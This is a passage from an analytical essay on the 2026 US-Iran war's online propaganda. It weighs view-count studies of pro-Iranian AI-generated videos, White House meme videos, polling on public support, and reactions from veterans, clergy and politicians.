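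Cyabra also blames fake accounts for more than its own figures support. It classed 19% of the accounts as fake and estimated that their content had generated 18 million "potential views". Even if those were all real views, they would make up only about an eighth of the 145 million total. Yet the report's conclusion credits the full total to a campaign that worked "by deploying tens of thousands of fake accounts". Most of the audience seems to have come through accounts Cyabra did not class as fake, presumably including those of ordinary people who believed or enjoyed the footage.

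The evidence that Tehran ran the campaign is suggestive at best. Cyabra cites identical videos and captions, bursts of more than a thousand posts each, and a hashtag, #israelterroriststate, that earlier Iranian operations had used. But TikTok users often copy successful videos, and any opponent of Israel could use that hashtag.

Cyabra's *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online* adds a second investigation, which ran to 23 March and followed 47 fake accounts whose videos drew over 40 million views. The videos, again not Lego films, showed flag-draped coffins in long processions, American soldiers begging for help, and children crying for a parent at war. Different accounts often used the same dialogue. One account drew 17 million of those views. It had posted harmless AI videos of children before the war, and Cyabra calls it a "sleeper agent". It could equally have belonged to somebody who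 made AI videos for money and switched to a subject that was getting clicks.

The largest independent figure comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that tracks extremism and disinformation. ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) covers two networks of accounts on X in the first month of the war. Analysts noticed the first accounts in their own "For You" feeds, where X's software chooses the posts, and then looked for others that had similar names and locations and reposted one another. One network had 23 accounts and 772 million views, and the other had 18 accounts and more than 370 million views.

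Forty-one accounts drew over 1.1 billion views in four weeks. Nearly two-thirds of the accounts in the larger network had paid for X's blue tick since February, and every account in the smaller one had it. Most posed as news outlets, and one had changed its name 69 times.

The billion views cover everything these accounts posted about the war. The larger network's most viewed post listed the countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz. The smaller network got its highest view count, 16.5 million, with a false rumour that Netanyahu was dead. Some of the material was AI-generated, including a depiction of a missile attack on Tel Aviv that got 11 million views, and the smaller network also shared Lego-style clips. About 200 of the larger network's posts mentioned Jeffrey Epstein, but they account for only around 2% of its views.

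Several Iranian embassies and a Russian diplomat shared posts from the larger network. Otherwise, ISD found no evidence of state backing, and it could not tell whether the people behind the accounts wanted money or an Iranian victory. RRM Canada nevertheless cites ISD's study to support its own statement that Iran's "broader AI-driven operations" had reached a billion views. ISD did not establish that Iran was behind the networks, and it did not limit its count to AI content.

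A second ISD study covers accounts that certainly belong to the Iranian state. Sikora and Bodnar (2026), in *Iran’s diplomats launch a meme war*, compared about 150 accounts of embassies and officials in the 50 days before the war and the 50 days after it started. Total views rose from 55 million to 896 million. The accounts posted almost four times as often, and average views per post rose just over fourfold, from about 5,200 to about 22,400. Multiplied together, these two changes account for the sixteenfold increase in total views, and they contributed about equally.

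Jokes helped the Iranian embassies reach more people. A video of Jesus attacking Trump, posted by the embassy in Tajikistan, had 24.1 million views, the most of any embassy post. The embassy in Zimbabwe got 6.9 million views for replying "We've lost the keys" to Trump's demand that Iran open the strait. The embassy in South Africa grew from about 4,000 followers to more than 150,000.

Sikora and Bodnar argue that the war alone cannot explain gains like these. They may be right, but the total also includes the foreign minister and the speaker of parliament, whose statements people would have wanted to read in any war with the United States. A comparison with Iranian officials who never made jokes would help test the argument. Sikora and Bodnar also suggest that the posts led people online to forget or ignore Iran's human rights abuses, but they did not ask any readers what they thought.

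RRM Canada is the only one of these groups to count the Lego-style videos separately. It estimates that they drew at least 83 million views in March on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. RRM Canada calls these "users" in its text and "views" in its graphs, but "views" must be more accurate, because platforms publish view counts and outside researchers cannot see how many separate people are behind them. It raises its estimate to 200 million to allow for videos the platforms had removed, but does not explain how it reached that number. Only about 4% of the views it counted came from accounts in Iran or Russia, so state media promoted the videos early on, but other people accounted for most of their spread.

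The number of accounts can also be misleading. A Clemson University study, reported by the Jerusalem Post, found at least 61 accounts linked to the Revolutionary Guard, some of which had previously posed as supporters of Scottish independence. Meta told Fox News that a third of the accounts on its platforms had been inactive during the war and that the rest had fewer than 2,000 followers combined.

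### Comparing the two sides

| Material | Period in 2026 | Platforms | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice video (Landers) | 5–19 March | X | over 64 million views |
| White House videos (official quoted in The Daily Beast) | four days, dates not given | not given | over 3 billion impressions |
| Pro-Iranian AI and altered content (Cyabra) | 28 February–7 March | X, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok | over 145 million views |
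| 47 fake accounts (Cyabra) | to 23 March | mainly TikTok | over 40 million views |
| Lego-style videos (RRM Canada) | March | Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube | at least 83 million views |
| Two pro-Iranian networks (ISD) | 28 February–27 March | X | over 1.1 billion views |
| Iranian embassies and officials (Sikora and Bodnar) | 28 February–18 April | X | 896 million views |

Two comparisons of view counts let readers pick the winner they prefer, and both are worthless. The one that favors Iran sets the embassies' 896 million views beside the Justice video's 64 million, but the embassies' total covers 40,000 posts. The White House comes out ahead if its 3 billion views are set beside the Lego videos' 83 million, but the first figure is a government's boast about unnamed platforms and the second is an outsider's estimate for four named ones.

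The Iranian rows can't be added up either, because the studies overlap in time and on X and probably count some of the same viewers. Some of the accounts may also have belonged to people with no connection to Iran.

The fairest comparison available is between single posts on X, where the Justice video got 64 million views and a post by the Iranian embassy in Tajikistan got 24.1 million. But the White House started with a far larger following, and the Iranian videos spread largely through copies on other people's accounts, which a single post's view count leaves out. One Brazilian user's repost of an Explosive Media film got 2.5 million views on X, about ten times as many as the group's own most popular Instagram post.

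### Opinion before the Justice video

The two polls that reporters most often cite alongside the White House's videos were too early to measure any effect of the Justice video. NBC released its poll on Wednesday 4 March, according to Raw Story's *GOP pollster issues stark warning to Trump over waning public support*. TRT World's *Most American voters disapprove of US war on Iran* reports that 52% of registered voters in that poll said the United States should not have struck Iran, and 54% disapproved of Trump's handling of Iran. Opposition to the strikes was strongest among young voters, with KTVZ reporting it at two-thirds of those under 35 and 53% of those aged 35 to 49.

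Marist Poll's *Majority of Americans Disapprove of U.S. Military Action in Iran* (2026), conducted for NPR and PBS, found that 56% of adults opposed the action and 44% supported it. Marist interviewed 1,591 people from 2 to 4 March, finishing the day before the White House posted the Justice video. It had found similar proportions in January, before the war began. Marist's summary breaks the answers down by party but not by military service or veteran household.

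These polls show that the White House was trying to sell the war to a country where more people opposed it than supported it. Its style appealed most to the age group that most disliked the strikes.

### Cheung's "positive effect on polling"

Cheung's claim on 13 March that the videos had "a positive effect on polling" rested on a remark by the MS NOW host Chris Jansing. Mediaite quotes Jansing saying that opposition to the strikes "dropped in a week by 12%" in a *Washington Post* poll. Opposition fell 12 percentage points, from 52% to 40%, and most of the drop may be due to how the *Post* asked the question.

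On 1 March the Post asked about Trump "ordering airstrikes against Iran" (Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Most Americans do not support latest Iran strikes, 3 polls find*, ABC News). The question in the second poll, on 6–9 March, was about the US military campaign and did not name Trump. Guskin and Schreier point out in *Has public opinion on the US striking Iran shifted* that his name often affects how people answer. A Democrat who would oppose almost anything Trump ordered might be less sure about a "military campaign".

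The method also changed. The polling firm SSRS ran both surveys, but it sent the first by text message, whereas SSRS's *What do Americans think about the U.S. war with Iran* describes the second as an online and telephone poll. Support rose only slightly, from 39% to 42%, while the share who were unsure rose from 9% to 17%, accounting for most of the drop in opposition.

The poll also could not have measured reactions to the video that Jansing played just before mentioning it. That was the *Wii Sports* video, which the White House posted on 12 March, three days after the Post finished its interviews.

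Cheung could have made a better case with another question in the same polls. In both, the Post asked whether the United States should continue the strikes. The share who said yes rose from 25% to 34%, more than chance would normally produce in samples of about 1,000. The rise was 12 points among Republicans and 11 among independents. The share who wanted the strikes to stop fell from 47% to 42%, but was still larger than the share who wanted them to continue.

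So some Americans probably did warm to the bombing during the week of the *Call of Duty* and Justice videos. But much else happened that week, and news of Khamenei's death could easily have made people keener to continue even without the videos. In Quinnipiac's poll of 6–8 March, 48% of voters called the killing of Khamenei and other Iranian leaders justified. Ramsay and Gallagher (2026), in *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag*, a University of Maryland review of polls on the war, count that among the results most favorable to the war in its first two months.

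Ipsos found no such shift in overall approval. It recorded 27% in favour of the strikes and 43% against just after they began, then 29% and 43% on 6–9 March. Over the same period, the share who had heard "a lot" about the strikes rose from 29% to 51%. The White House and newspapers may both have contributed to that attention. Quinnipiac's poll, taken over nearly the same days, found 53% of registered voters opposed and 40% in favour, according to OPB's *What Americans think about the war in Iran, according to recent polls* (2026).

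Roughly two-thirds of respondents in both the Post and the Ipsos polls said Trump had not clearly explained the war's goals. The Post's figure had not improved since 1 March. An explanation of those goals was perhaps what the public most clearly wanted from the White House, and the video, a montage of film stars, was unlikely to provide one.

### The months that followed

Presidents often gain support when a war starts, which political scientists call the rally-round-the-flag effect. Ramsay and Gallagher cite gains of 26 points for Jimmy Carter after Iranian students seized the American embassy in 1979 and 39 points for George W. Bush after the attacks of 11 September. Trump's approval rating was 41% just before this war and 39% on the day of the April ceasefire. It then stayed flat for months before falling again in late July, when renewed fighting killed more Americans.

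Ramsay and Gallagher reviewed the polls from the war's first two months and concluded that support for it never rose in response to anything the administration did or said. A change in how Ipsos handled unsure respondents might explain one apparent exception, a rise in approval from 29% on 6–9 March to 38% on 13–15 March, the kind of jump Cheung was boasting about. In the earlier poll, 26% were unsure, and many of them would have had to pick a side if Ipsos gave people less room to say so the second time. Marist's poll shows how much this can matter, because its two answers add up to 100% and it found 44% support, far more than the 27% Ipsos found at almost the same time.

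Support then fell. Ipsos found 35% in late March. YouGov found 35% on 17 March, 34% on 7 April and 31% on 20 April, although it switched from asking about "attacks on Iran" to "the war with Iran", and questions that used the word "war" generally found the least support. In AP-NORC's *Most say the United States’ recent military actions against Iran have gone* (2026), published on 25 March, six in ten adults thought the military action had gone too far. By the end of April, 61% told ABC News and the Post that using force had been a mistake. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the Iraq and Vietnam wars took years, and many more American deaths, to become that unpopular.

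The polls also happened to cover some of the videos' messages. The voice in the *Call of Duty* video says "We're winning this fight", and the Justice video ends with "Flawless Victory". When YouGov asked Americans in early April who was winning, 34% said the United States, 34% said neither side and 17% said Iran. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 16–22 March, 54% correctly expected the war to last more than six months.

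None of this proves that the videos failed. Petrol prices rose, Americans died and Iran kept the strait closed, and support might have fallen further without the videos. National polls are also poorly suited to measuring the effect of a campaign aimed at one group. If the videos had persuaded one in ten men under 30, the figure for all adults would have moved by about one point, less than the margin of error.

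### Young men and Trump's divided base

Young men matter most to the White House's strategy, but the least is known about them. NBC's figure for voters under 35 combines men and women and predates the Justice video. Mike Nellis, a Democratic strategist, told NBC that Trump's numbers with young men were "plummeting" because "they don't want this crap", according to NBC News Clone, but he gave no figures and has a partisan interest in the claim. A useful test would require asking enough young men the same question before 3 March and again a few weeks later, ideally also asking whether they had seen the videos.

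Matthew Baum, who studies global communications at Harvard, told Reuters that Trump's followers are usually "ready to follow wherever he leads", which is why his posts work so well on them. But Trump had campaigned against foreign wars, and Baum thought his base was "not exactly entirely on board" with this one, so memes that flatter supporters for already agreeing are less effective.

The polls partly support this. Marist found that 84% of Republicans approved of the first strikes, and the Post found 81%. But only 54% favoured a long campaign at the start, according to Post figures quoted by The Week. So the division Baum described was more about how long to keep striking Iran than whether to strike it at all.

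Republicans then became somewhat more united. The 54% had risen to 66% by 6–9 March, and Ipsos found that their approval of the strikes had risen from 55% to 66%. These increases are consistent with the videos persuading their intended audience, but support also usually rises when a party's own president is fighting a war, and no poll separated Republicans who had watched the videos from those who hadn't. By late March, 52% of Republicans told AP-NORC that the military action had been about right.

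### An experiment with Chinese videos

An experiment could separate the effect of the videos from that of everything else that happened in March. Researchers would randomly assign people to watch the Justice video, plain CENTCOM footage or something unrelated, and then ask every group about the war. The closest good evidence comes from a study of another country's propaganda.

Incerti and colleagues built a working copy of TikTok and recruited about 8,600 Americans to use it for four minutes each. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group got videos from Chinese state media, another got videos by influencers who praise China without openly working for it, and the third saw only entertainment. A fifth of the participants had to watch everything, while the others could skip videos, as on the real app. Afterwards, participants answered questions about China, its economy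 and its political system.

The influencers' videos made Americans like China more, but the state media's videos made them like it less, although the researchers had predicted that both kinds would help. People who were free to skip watched the two kinds for about equally long, so anyone who had only the viewing figures would have judged them equally successful.

That is a good reason not to count each of the 64 million views as a small success. The same could apply to Iran's Lego films, whose makers presented themselves as a group of friends and so looked more like the influencers than like state television. Earlier research is also mixed. Incerti and colleagues cite one study that found no detectable effect from Russia's Twitter operation during the 2016 election, and others in which Chinese state television greatly changed viewers' opinions.

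The Chinese experiment is a limited guide to the Iran war. Its most effective videos were cheerful ones about China's advanced economy, without bombs or insults. Participants knew beforehand that they might see material from the Chinese government, which may have made them wary, and they answered the questions straight after watching, so the effect might have faded within days. Most importantly, they were Americans judging a foreign state, while the White House was addressing its own citizens, many of whom had voted for the president and already had firm opinions about him.

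## How veterans, clergy, politicians and supporters judged it

Without such an experiment, the best guide to how Americans judged the videos is what individuals chose to say about them. Most of the people reporters quoted disapproved, but for different reasons, and several were really objecting to the war.

### The American dead

Tammy Duckworth, a Democratic senator from Illinois, lost both legs in 2004 when Iraqi insurgents shot down the Black Hawk helicopter she was flying. Stoddart reported that after the Justice video appeared, Duckworth wrote on X that six Americans were dead, "And you're calling this a flawless victory." Both parts of her statement are accurate. A defender could answer that the phrase, which comes from *Mortal Kombat*, referred only to the strikes on screen, though in the game it means winning without taking damage.

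In the same post, Duckworth called the war "illegal" and "unjustified". That is a separate argument, and a supporter of the war could still share her disgust at the phrase. Her objection also seems to have been more than partisan. On Memorial Day, the Democratic National Committee posted the names and faces of 13 dead service members under a line about "Trump's war with Iran". Duckworth condemned her own party's post as "distasteful", and the committee deleted it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tammy Duckworth blasts 'distasteful' Memorial Day social media post by DNC* (2026).

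Other Democrats made much the same complaint. Representative Ted Lieu, an Air Force veteran, answered the White House with a photograph of a dignified transfer and asked how it planned to protect the troops. Senator Raphael Warnock wrote of "flag draped coffins" coming home while the White House posted jokes. *The White House's 'memeification' of war with Iran sparks scrutiny* (2026) quotes both men. As members of the opposition, Lieu and Warnock would probably have criticized a solemn video too.

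Joe Buccino's reaction is harder to attribute to party politics. Buccino is a retired army colonel who served four tours in Afghanistan and Iraq and was once a spokesman for CENTCOM, the command whose footage the White House was editing into the videos. He told The Washington Post, in the report that the Daily Herald reprinted, that the videos filled him with disgust and seemed "almost obscene" beside the suffering involved. Connor Crehan, an Iraq veteran who co-hosts a military podcast for Barstool Sports, was milder. He said he didn't "love the idea" of hype videos after seeing friends die, and that some veterans who strongly support the military also found them in poor taste. Barstool's audience includes many young men who like sport and jokes, so Crehan is unlikely to have been confused by the format.

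Gold Star families, the relatives of service members who died in war, reacted differently. Karen Meredith, whose son died in Iraq in 2004, said in the same report that living with the videos every day was "like a thousand cuts". Meredith is an anti-war activist who works with Gold Star families for VoteVets, a left-leaning veterans' group. Bonnie Carroll, whose husband died in an army plane crash in 1992, founded a large charity for bereaved military families. She said the war itself had brought back people's grief, but that the families she works with "kind of rise above all that chatter".

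Karee White is an army veteran with seven children who have served. One of her daughters has needed full-time care since a severe injury in Afghanistan in 2014. White was even more tentative, telling Landers that she had seen only "a little bit" of the videos and would find it disturbing if they reduced the war to a game, "if that's been in fact what's happening".

Anna Kelly responded for the White House, telling Axios that nobody was mocking the troops. Taken literally, she was right, since none of the known videos contains a joke about an American casualty. But Buccino objected to any joking about the operation, because he thought it trivialized what the country is asking people to die for. Whether he is right depends on what a person thinks the dead are owed, which the videos can't settle.

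The administration also mourned. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of his "profound sadness and gratitude" when he named four of the first six dead, according to Interaksyon. The White House posted photographs of Trump at a later transfer of six bodies, apparently those of a tanker crew, with the message "their courage will never be forgotten". The New Republic's *Trump Disrespects Troops' Families to Hype Himself Up* objected to those photographs too, because the families had reportedly asked for restrictions on the press. It is unclear whether they also asked the White House not to publish its own.

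Critics also complained that the videos misrepresent the people doing the fighting. Melanie Garson, who teaches international security at University College London, argued in Forces News' *Trump's use of gameplay footage to promote Iran war undermines troops* that turning soldiers' work into a cartoon "de-professionalises" them, because no professional soldier celebrates anyone's death. In NPR's *White House 'gamifying' Iran war updates* (2026), a commentator who had covered many Americans in combat recalled hearing them swear and exult at surviving, but never rejoice over a dead enemy. Garson's claim is sweeping, and soldiers may talk differently when no reporter is present. Still, Trump was less restrained than the troops the commentator described. In a March post that Schwartz quotes, he wrote of killing Iran's "deranged scumbags", "What a great honor it is to do so!"

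### Cupich and the Iranian dead

While most of the politicians began with American losses, Blase Cupich, the Catholic archbishop of Chicago, began with Iranian ones. In *A Call to Conscience*, Cupich (2026) contrasted the caption of the Justice video with the deaths of more than 1,000 Iranians by then, among them many children whose "fatal mistake", he wrote, was to go to school. He also said that the post dishonoured the six dead Americans.

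Cupich wrote that a "hit" leaves a grieving family and doesn't score points, and that viewers who treat it as entertainment stop seeing that family. He argued that viewers also lose some of their own humanity when destruction thrills them. He thought that people become addicted to the spectacle of explosions and barely notice as they grow numb to the harm.

Besides the White House videos, Cupich cited Kalshi, a company that lets people bet on events, which had just paid $2.2 million to settle complaints about how it paid out wagers on Khamenei's removal. Axios reported that people had bet more than $1 billion on the strikes and on regime change, and that another betting site, Polymarket, had briefly taken wagers on when somebody would set off a nuclear weapon. These bets support Cupich's point that Americans were already treating the war as a game. But because nobody needed a White House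 video to place them, they also make it harder to say how much the videos contributed to that attitude.

The White House could have answered that the clips mostly show launchers, ships and vehicles, which armies are allowed to destroy, and that the Iranian government had itself killed thousands of protesters that winter. Someone could accept both points and still agree with Cupich about "Hole in one!", because a lawful strike can kill a conscript with a mother. His claim was a moral one about how to look at such a death. Nobody seriously disputed the facts behind it, the dead and the school, though the exact numbers were disputed.

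Some in the Catholic Church supported Cupich. The Archdiocese of Santa Fe reissued his statement on 8 March, and the Viatorians, a religious order, declared their solidarity with it. Cardinal Robert McElroy of Washington called the war itself neither "morally legitimate" nor "just", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Pope Leo XIV was more careful, calling for diplomacy without assigning blame. He then asked, without naming anyone, whether Christian leaders who go to war have the courage to examine their consciences and go to confession.

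Schulte (2026), in *Cardinal Blase Cupich condemns White House videos on Iran war conflict*, reported that Cupich said the pope shared his thoughts about war, but this doesn't establish what the pope thought of the videos. The views of two cardinals and a religious order also don't show what ordinary American Catholics thought. Cupich had criticised the administration several times before.

### When the White House posted

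Some of the anger was about the timing of the posts. The Express Tribune noted that the White House posted the Justice video a day after the Pentagon named two of the six soldiers who died in Kuwait. On 8 March, The Washington Post and others reported on a video of an American Tomahawk missile striking near the school in Minab. On 9 March, the White House posted a missile montage set to the rapper Nelly's "Here Comes the Boom".

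The Daily Herald report gives most prominence to 12 March, when the *Wii Sports* video appeared and a refuelling plane crashed in Iraq, killing all six of its crew. This example is weaker than it sounds because the plane went down at about 2 p.m. Washington time and CENTCOM did not confirm the first four deaths until early the next day, according to CBS News' *4 crew members killed in crash of American KC-135 refueling aircraft*. The military announced later that day that all six were dead, as PBS News (2026) reported. When The New Republic wrote about the video, it still put the American toll at seven, the figure from before the crash.

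The White House probably posted its video of cartoon bowlers before the public knew that anyone had died, and possibly before the plane had crashed. Officials may have heard about the crash before the public, but nobody has shown that the people running the account knew. A fairer complaint is that they left the video up afterwards. The family of Tyler Simmons, one of the airmen on board, told an Ohio television station that they believed his death "could have been prevented". The Daily Beast's *Family of Fallen Airman Rages at Trump's 'Uncalled For' War* presents this as anger at the war, and the quoted remarks don't mention the video.

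The same post clashed much more clearly with the New York Times report that the military's own investigators blamed an American missile for the school strike. That news had been public for a day when the White House posted "Hole in one!"

The White House made about a dozen such videos in two weeks, while people were dying every day, so some were bound to appear around the time of a funeral. These dates therefore don't prove that anyone meant to be cruel, but the staff knew they were posting during a war and could have foreseen the overlap.

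### Whether the videos replaced a case for the war

James Glassman, who ran the State Department's communication with foreign publics under President George W. Bush, told Reuters that Washington should be telling Iranians why it was bombing their country, "not how we are blowing stuff up". He thought the White House was trying to sell the war by making it look cool, after it had already started. Kristopher Purcell, who worked in Bush's White House before the invasion of Iraq, called this "an insane way to do things". He told Landers that Bush's staff had spent many months on allies, the United Nations and Congress, whereas Trump had allowed "no public debate" before the bombing.

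It would be hard to accuse these two men of pacifism or loyalty to the Democrats. But their comparison with the Bush administration is awkward. The administration made a long, sober case for invading Iraq, and its central claim, that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, turned out to be false. Opponents can test the claims in a public argument, which they can't do with a montage, but arguing solemnly for months doesn't guarantee that those claims are true.

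John Vick, a veteran of the Marines and the Navy who runs the conservative advocacy group Concerned Veterans for America, was probably the least hostile of the critics. He said that the military's success deserved celebration, but objected that making light of war "obfuscates the cost of open-ended conflict", according to a statement quoted in the Daily Herald report. He said veterans wanted the Pentagon to tell them how and when the war would end. Duckworth wanted the explanation to come through Congress. In a Senate speech on 25 March, she told the administration that lawmakers were "not hard to find" (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, 2026).

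Vick and Duckworth would disagree about almost everything else, including whether the war was worth fighting, so their agreement here is fairly good evidence that the complaint doesn't depend on opposing the war.

The videos mostly didn't make a case for the war. Schwartz contrasts them with *Why We Fight*, the documentary series that the Hollywood director Frank Capra made for the US government during the Second World War to explain who the enemies were and why America had to defeat them. He slightly overstates the contrast when he writes that the White House's clips "never" try to explain the war's purpose, since the caption of the *Grand Theft Auto* post listed three aims. But the caption didn't explain why those aims required a war that February.

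Nobody expects a 42-second video to explain a war as a presidential address would. Officials stated the war's aims elsewhere, and Hegseth gave briefings. The videos would have mattered little if officials had made a clear case there, but apparently they hadn't, since about two-thirds of Americans said in polls that Trump had not clearly explained the war's goals. The whole administration was responsible for that failure, and deleting every meme would not have fixed it. Glassman and Purcell have a stronger argument if they mean only that the memes were a strange use of time.

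Garson also thought that clips treating the war as a cartoon undercut officials' claims that it was just and a way to liberate Iranians, and made it harder for allies to join. The clips' tone clearly contradicted those claims, but America's allies were reluctant to join a war they had not started, and there is no sign that a video changed any of their minds.

### Whether they make war easier to start

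Joey Coon, who deployed to Iraq with the Army National Guard in 2005, told The Washington Post that the videos could create an "emotional distance" between the public and real suffering and lower the threshold for what Americans will tolerate. "If war is a game, then it's pretty easy to press start," he said in the Daily Herald reprint. He said the country had expected the Iraq war to be quick, but his friends were still dying as a consequence of it, including one the month before.

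Peter Loge, who directs a project on ethics in political communication at George Washington University, made a similar argument in *The White House's 'memeification' of war with Iran sparks scrutiny*. He compared the videos to professional wrestling, in which the performers can really get hurt but the audience comes for the spectacle. He said that turning a war into a cartoon makes people forget it is real.

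Coon's prediction could be tested with an experiment like the one with Chinese videos, by asking viewers how many casualties they would accept in a future war. Nobody appears to have run one. Support for the war fell through the spring of 2026 while the White House kept posting, which fits his fear poorly. He might answer that the habit forms slowly and that a few months of polls would miss it. That may be true, but it would also mean the claim can't be tested for years.

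Rosa Brooks, a law professor at Georgetown University and former senior Pentagon official, told The Washington Post that military families tend to back a war because they know thousands of people are doing their best in it. But she said this support could fade if deaths mount and families come to feel that leaders are treating troops "like pawns in a game". Coon thought the jokes might make Americans too willing to fight, whereas on Brooks's view they could make military families less willing. Both could be right, since most Americans don't have relatives in the military.

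Jim White, Karee's husband and also an army veteran, told Landers that "the more dangerous thing" was how few Americans had died, rather than the videos. He thought an easy war tempts a country to go further than it should. If he is right, plain CENTCOM footage of one successful strike after another would carry much of the same risk.

None of these people can speak for veterans as a group. Reporters were writing about a backlash, so they called people who were part of it. Early polls by The Washington Post and Fox News found more support for the strikes in veteran households than elsewhere, so the veterans in the news were probably more critical of the war than most veterans. But supporting the strikes doesn't mean liking the memes, as Vick shows, and no published poll seems to have measured what veterans thought of the videos.

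### The case for the videos

The best defence of the Justice video starts with the belief that Iran's government is murderous, that its missiles threatened Americans, and that destroying them was right. For someone who believes this, each explosion in the video is good news, and there is no shame in enjoying it. Hegseth has long wanted a military with a "warrior ethos", and the Washington Examiner placed the videos in that tradition. On this view, earlier governments were solemn because they were embarrassed about winning, not because they respected the dead, and their solemnity saved no lives.

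Supporters add that people can't back a war they never hear about. Malcolm Davis, a 21-year-old student in Georgia who had helped turn out voters for Trump in 2024, said in the Daily Herald report that the memes worked because they showed "how strong and powerful America is on the world stage". He understood why some people found them tasteless, "but it is what it is". Someone his age is unlikely to sit through a Pentagon briefing, but he would at least learn from a montage that his country is at war. Axios, in an article critical of the videos, conceded that they had projected strength and shocked people, as the White House wanted.

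Americans who are shocked that their government made the war look like a game are open to a charge of hypocrisy, because their country recruits teenagers with games. The Pentagon has done so since at least 2002, when it released its own shooting game, *America's Army*, and it sends recruiters to gaming conventions, according to the Associated Press report in Outlook India's *What Do Sports Footage Have To Do With The Iran War?*. Garson told Forces News that the Pentagon also invested heavily in games like *Call of Duty* after 2001, although that series is a commercial product and *America's Army* is the clearer example. Americans have also paid for decades to watch actors blow things up in US Navy jets, with the military's encouragement.

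Ray Deptula, who retired from the Navy as a commander after 24 years, told the Associated Press that he could see the appeal of the videos. He said that many young men enlist, as he did, because they want to be cool like the people in action films. But he warned that "that's not what your life is going to be like", because military life is mostly hard work and humility. Jeff Fromm, who writes about marketing to the young, doubted that the appeal would last, since many young people care whether an organisation is open and what it stands for.

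These arguments are strong against anyone who thinks the White House invented the glamour of war, but weaker against Cupich, because enjoying fictional violence doesn't commit anyone to enjoying the real thing. Nobody dies when a player calls in an air strike, and a cinema audience knows that the actors are unharmed. Purcell directed the hypocrisy charge at the administration instead, pointing out to Landers that it usually responds to mass shootings by blaming violent games and films. Trump did blame video games after two massacres in 2019. If he was right that they make killing seem trivial, it was odd for his staff to borrow from them to promote a war.

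The argument about attention justifies making videos short and loud, but a short, loud video could still show who fired the missile and why. Davis was giving his own view of the memes, and he was already a Trump campaigner, so his approval doesn't show that they won over anyone who wasn't. Most of the other defenders whom reporters quoted worked in the White House press office.

### *Call of Duty* players and creators

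People who play *Call of Duty* for a living mostly reacted with astonishment. After the White House posted its *Call of Duty* video on 4 March, Swagg, a creator with more than half a million followers on X, asked "What timeline is this?" The streamer Jake Lucky said it "was not on the bingo card". James Godoy, who has over a million subscribers on YouTube, wrote only "Holy." Courthouse News' *'Not on the bingo card'*, which collected these posts, contrasted them with the open anger of people in politics such as Paul Rieckhoff, a veterans' activist, who called the video "juvenile and unacceptable".

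The players' posts don't clearly express approval or horror. A creator whose income depends on the game may prefer not to offend half of the audience. The posts do show that the video reached people who talk to millions of gamers, which was presumably part of the White House's aim.

Chance Glasco, one of the founders of the studio behind the series, responded that after Activision fired two of the studio's leaders in 2010, the company put "very awkward pressure" on the developers to make their next game about Iran attacking Israel. He said most of them were disgusted and the idea died. This is one man's recollection and not quite a verdict on the video, but it complicates the claim that war games simply glorify whatever Washington wants, since by his account the developers refused to make this one.

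### Trump's own voters

Trump's supporters were arguing about the war before the Justice video existed. In the war's first days, a reporter asked him about the rebellion among them, and he replied that MAGA, the movement named after his slogan "Make America Great Again", "loves what I'm doing — every aspect of it" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Nathan Hughes, who went to prison for his part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and was pardoned by Trump, disliked the videos. In March he asked on X why the White House was posting "cringe memes" of bombs just after an elementary school full of children had been blown up, and added that he had voted for Trump three times but not for this. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Goons Turn on Trump Over White House's Insane Iran Memes* also quotes his view that the videos appealed only to "boomers", meaning Americans now in their sixties and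 seventies. If he was right, the White House had missed its young audience, but he offered no evidence.

He and the other dissenters were a minority in their party. More than eight in ten Republicans approved of the first strikes, and news outlets are more likely to cover a pardoned rioter who attacks Trump than a Republican who is indifferent to the video. The dissenters' posts show that some of Trump's voters were angry but give little idea of how many.

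Mike Wilnau, a 27-year-old Republican running for Congress in Florida, announced that he was "done with all of it". He apparently objected to the subject of the *Wii Sports* video, not its format. When he shared it, he wrote that it "would be so funny" if it were about mass deportations, the cost of living or the public execution of what he called "the Epstein class". He then dismissed the video with an antisemitic term for worthless entertainment.

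## What scholars say is new, and whether the video counts as slopaganda

Critics of the White House's videos often called them unprecedented. An expert in a Nexstar Media report (2026) called the posts "ill-fitting" with American history. Axios wrote in March that packaging live combat as social media content and "scoring real kills in real time" for millions of people was "a first in the history of American warfare", though it accepted that the Trump administration had invented neither propaganda nor the gamification of war.

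### Cartoons, gun cameras and "Bomb Iran"

The caption of the Justice video comes from the *Superman* radio serial, which gave its hero the motto about truth, justice and the American way in 1942, soon after the United States entered the Second World War. In a cinema cartoon from the same year, Superman sabotages ships in a Japanese port. The US Treasury commissioned a Disney cartoon in which Donald Duck learns to pay his income tax promptly because the money will buy weapons. In Britain, Charles Ridley of the Ministry of Information made what would now be called a meme, recutting shots of Hitler and his marching soldiers so that they seem to dance to "The Lambeth Walk", a popular show tune.

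RTÉ describes older war propaganda as formal and centralised, and says people recognised it because "it looked like propaganda". That description applies to a ministry's posters but hardly to the wartime Donald Duck cartoons. Tal Hagin, an information warfare analyst, sees more continuity, and in Axios' *The first AI-era war is a "slopaganda" battle to control memes* (2026) calls Iran's Lego videos "no different than" the posters of the 1940s, because both are simple, attractive and easy for anybody to understand. One large difference between the wartime cartoons and the Justice video is that the ships Superman wrecks in the cartoons are drawings.

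American generals were already getting laughs from real strike footage in 1991. At televised Gulf War briefings in Saudi Arabia, they played recordings from the cameras on their aircraft. In the most famous clip, a driver crosses a bridge under the crosshairs moments before a bomb hits it. General Norman Schwarzkopf called him "the luckiest man in Iraq", and the reporters laughed. Some people called the conflict the Nintendo war. The clips gave a misleading picture of the bombing, because fewer than one in ten of the bombs dropped on Iraq were guided. Still, Schwarzkopf explained what the pilots were aiming at, and the driver he joked about escaped.

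Schwartz compared the *Wii Sports* video with the Islamic State group's films. In 2014 the group's supporters released a trailer made from *Grand Theft Auto V*, boasting that the group's fighters did on real battlefields what players did on a screen. But the group's films often lingered on victims' faces because it wanted viewers to watch people die, while the White House's videos show almost no people.

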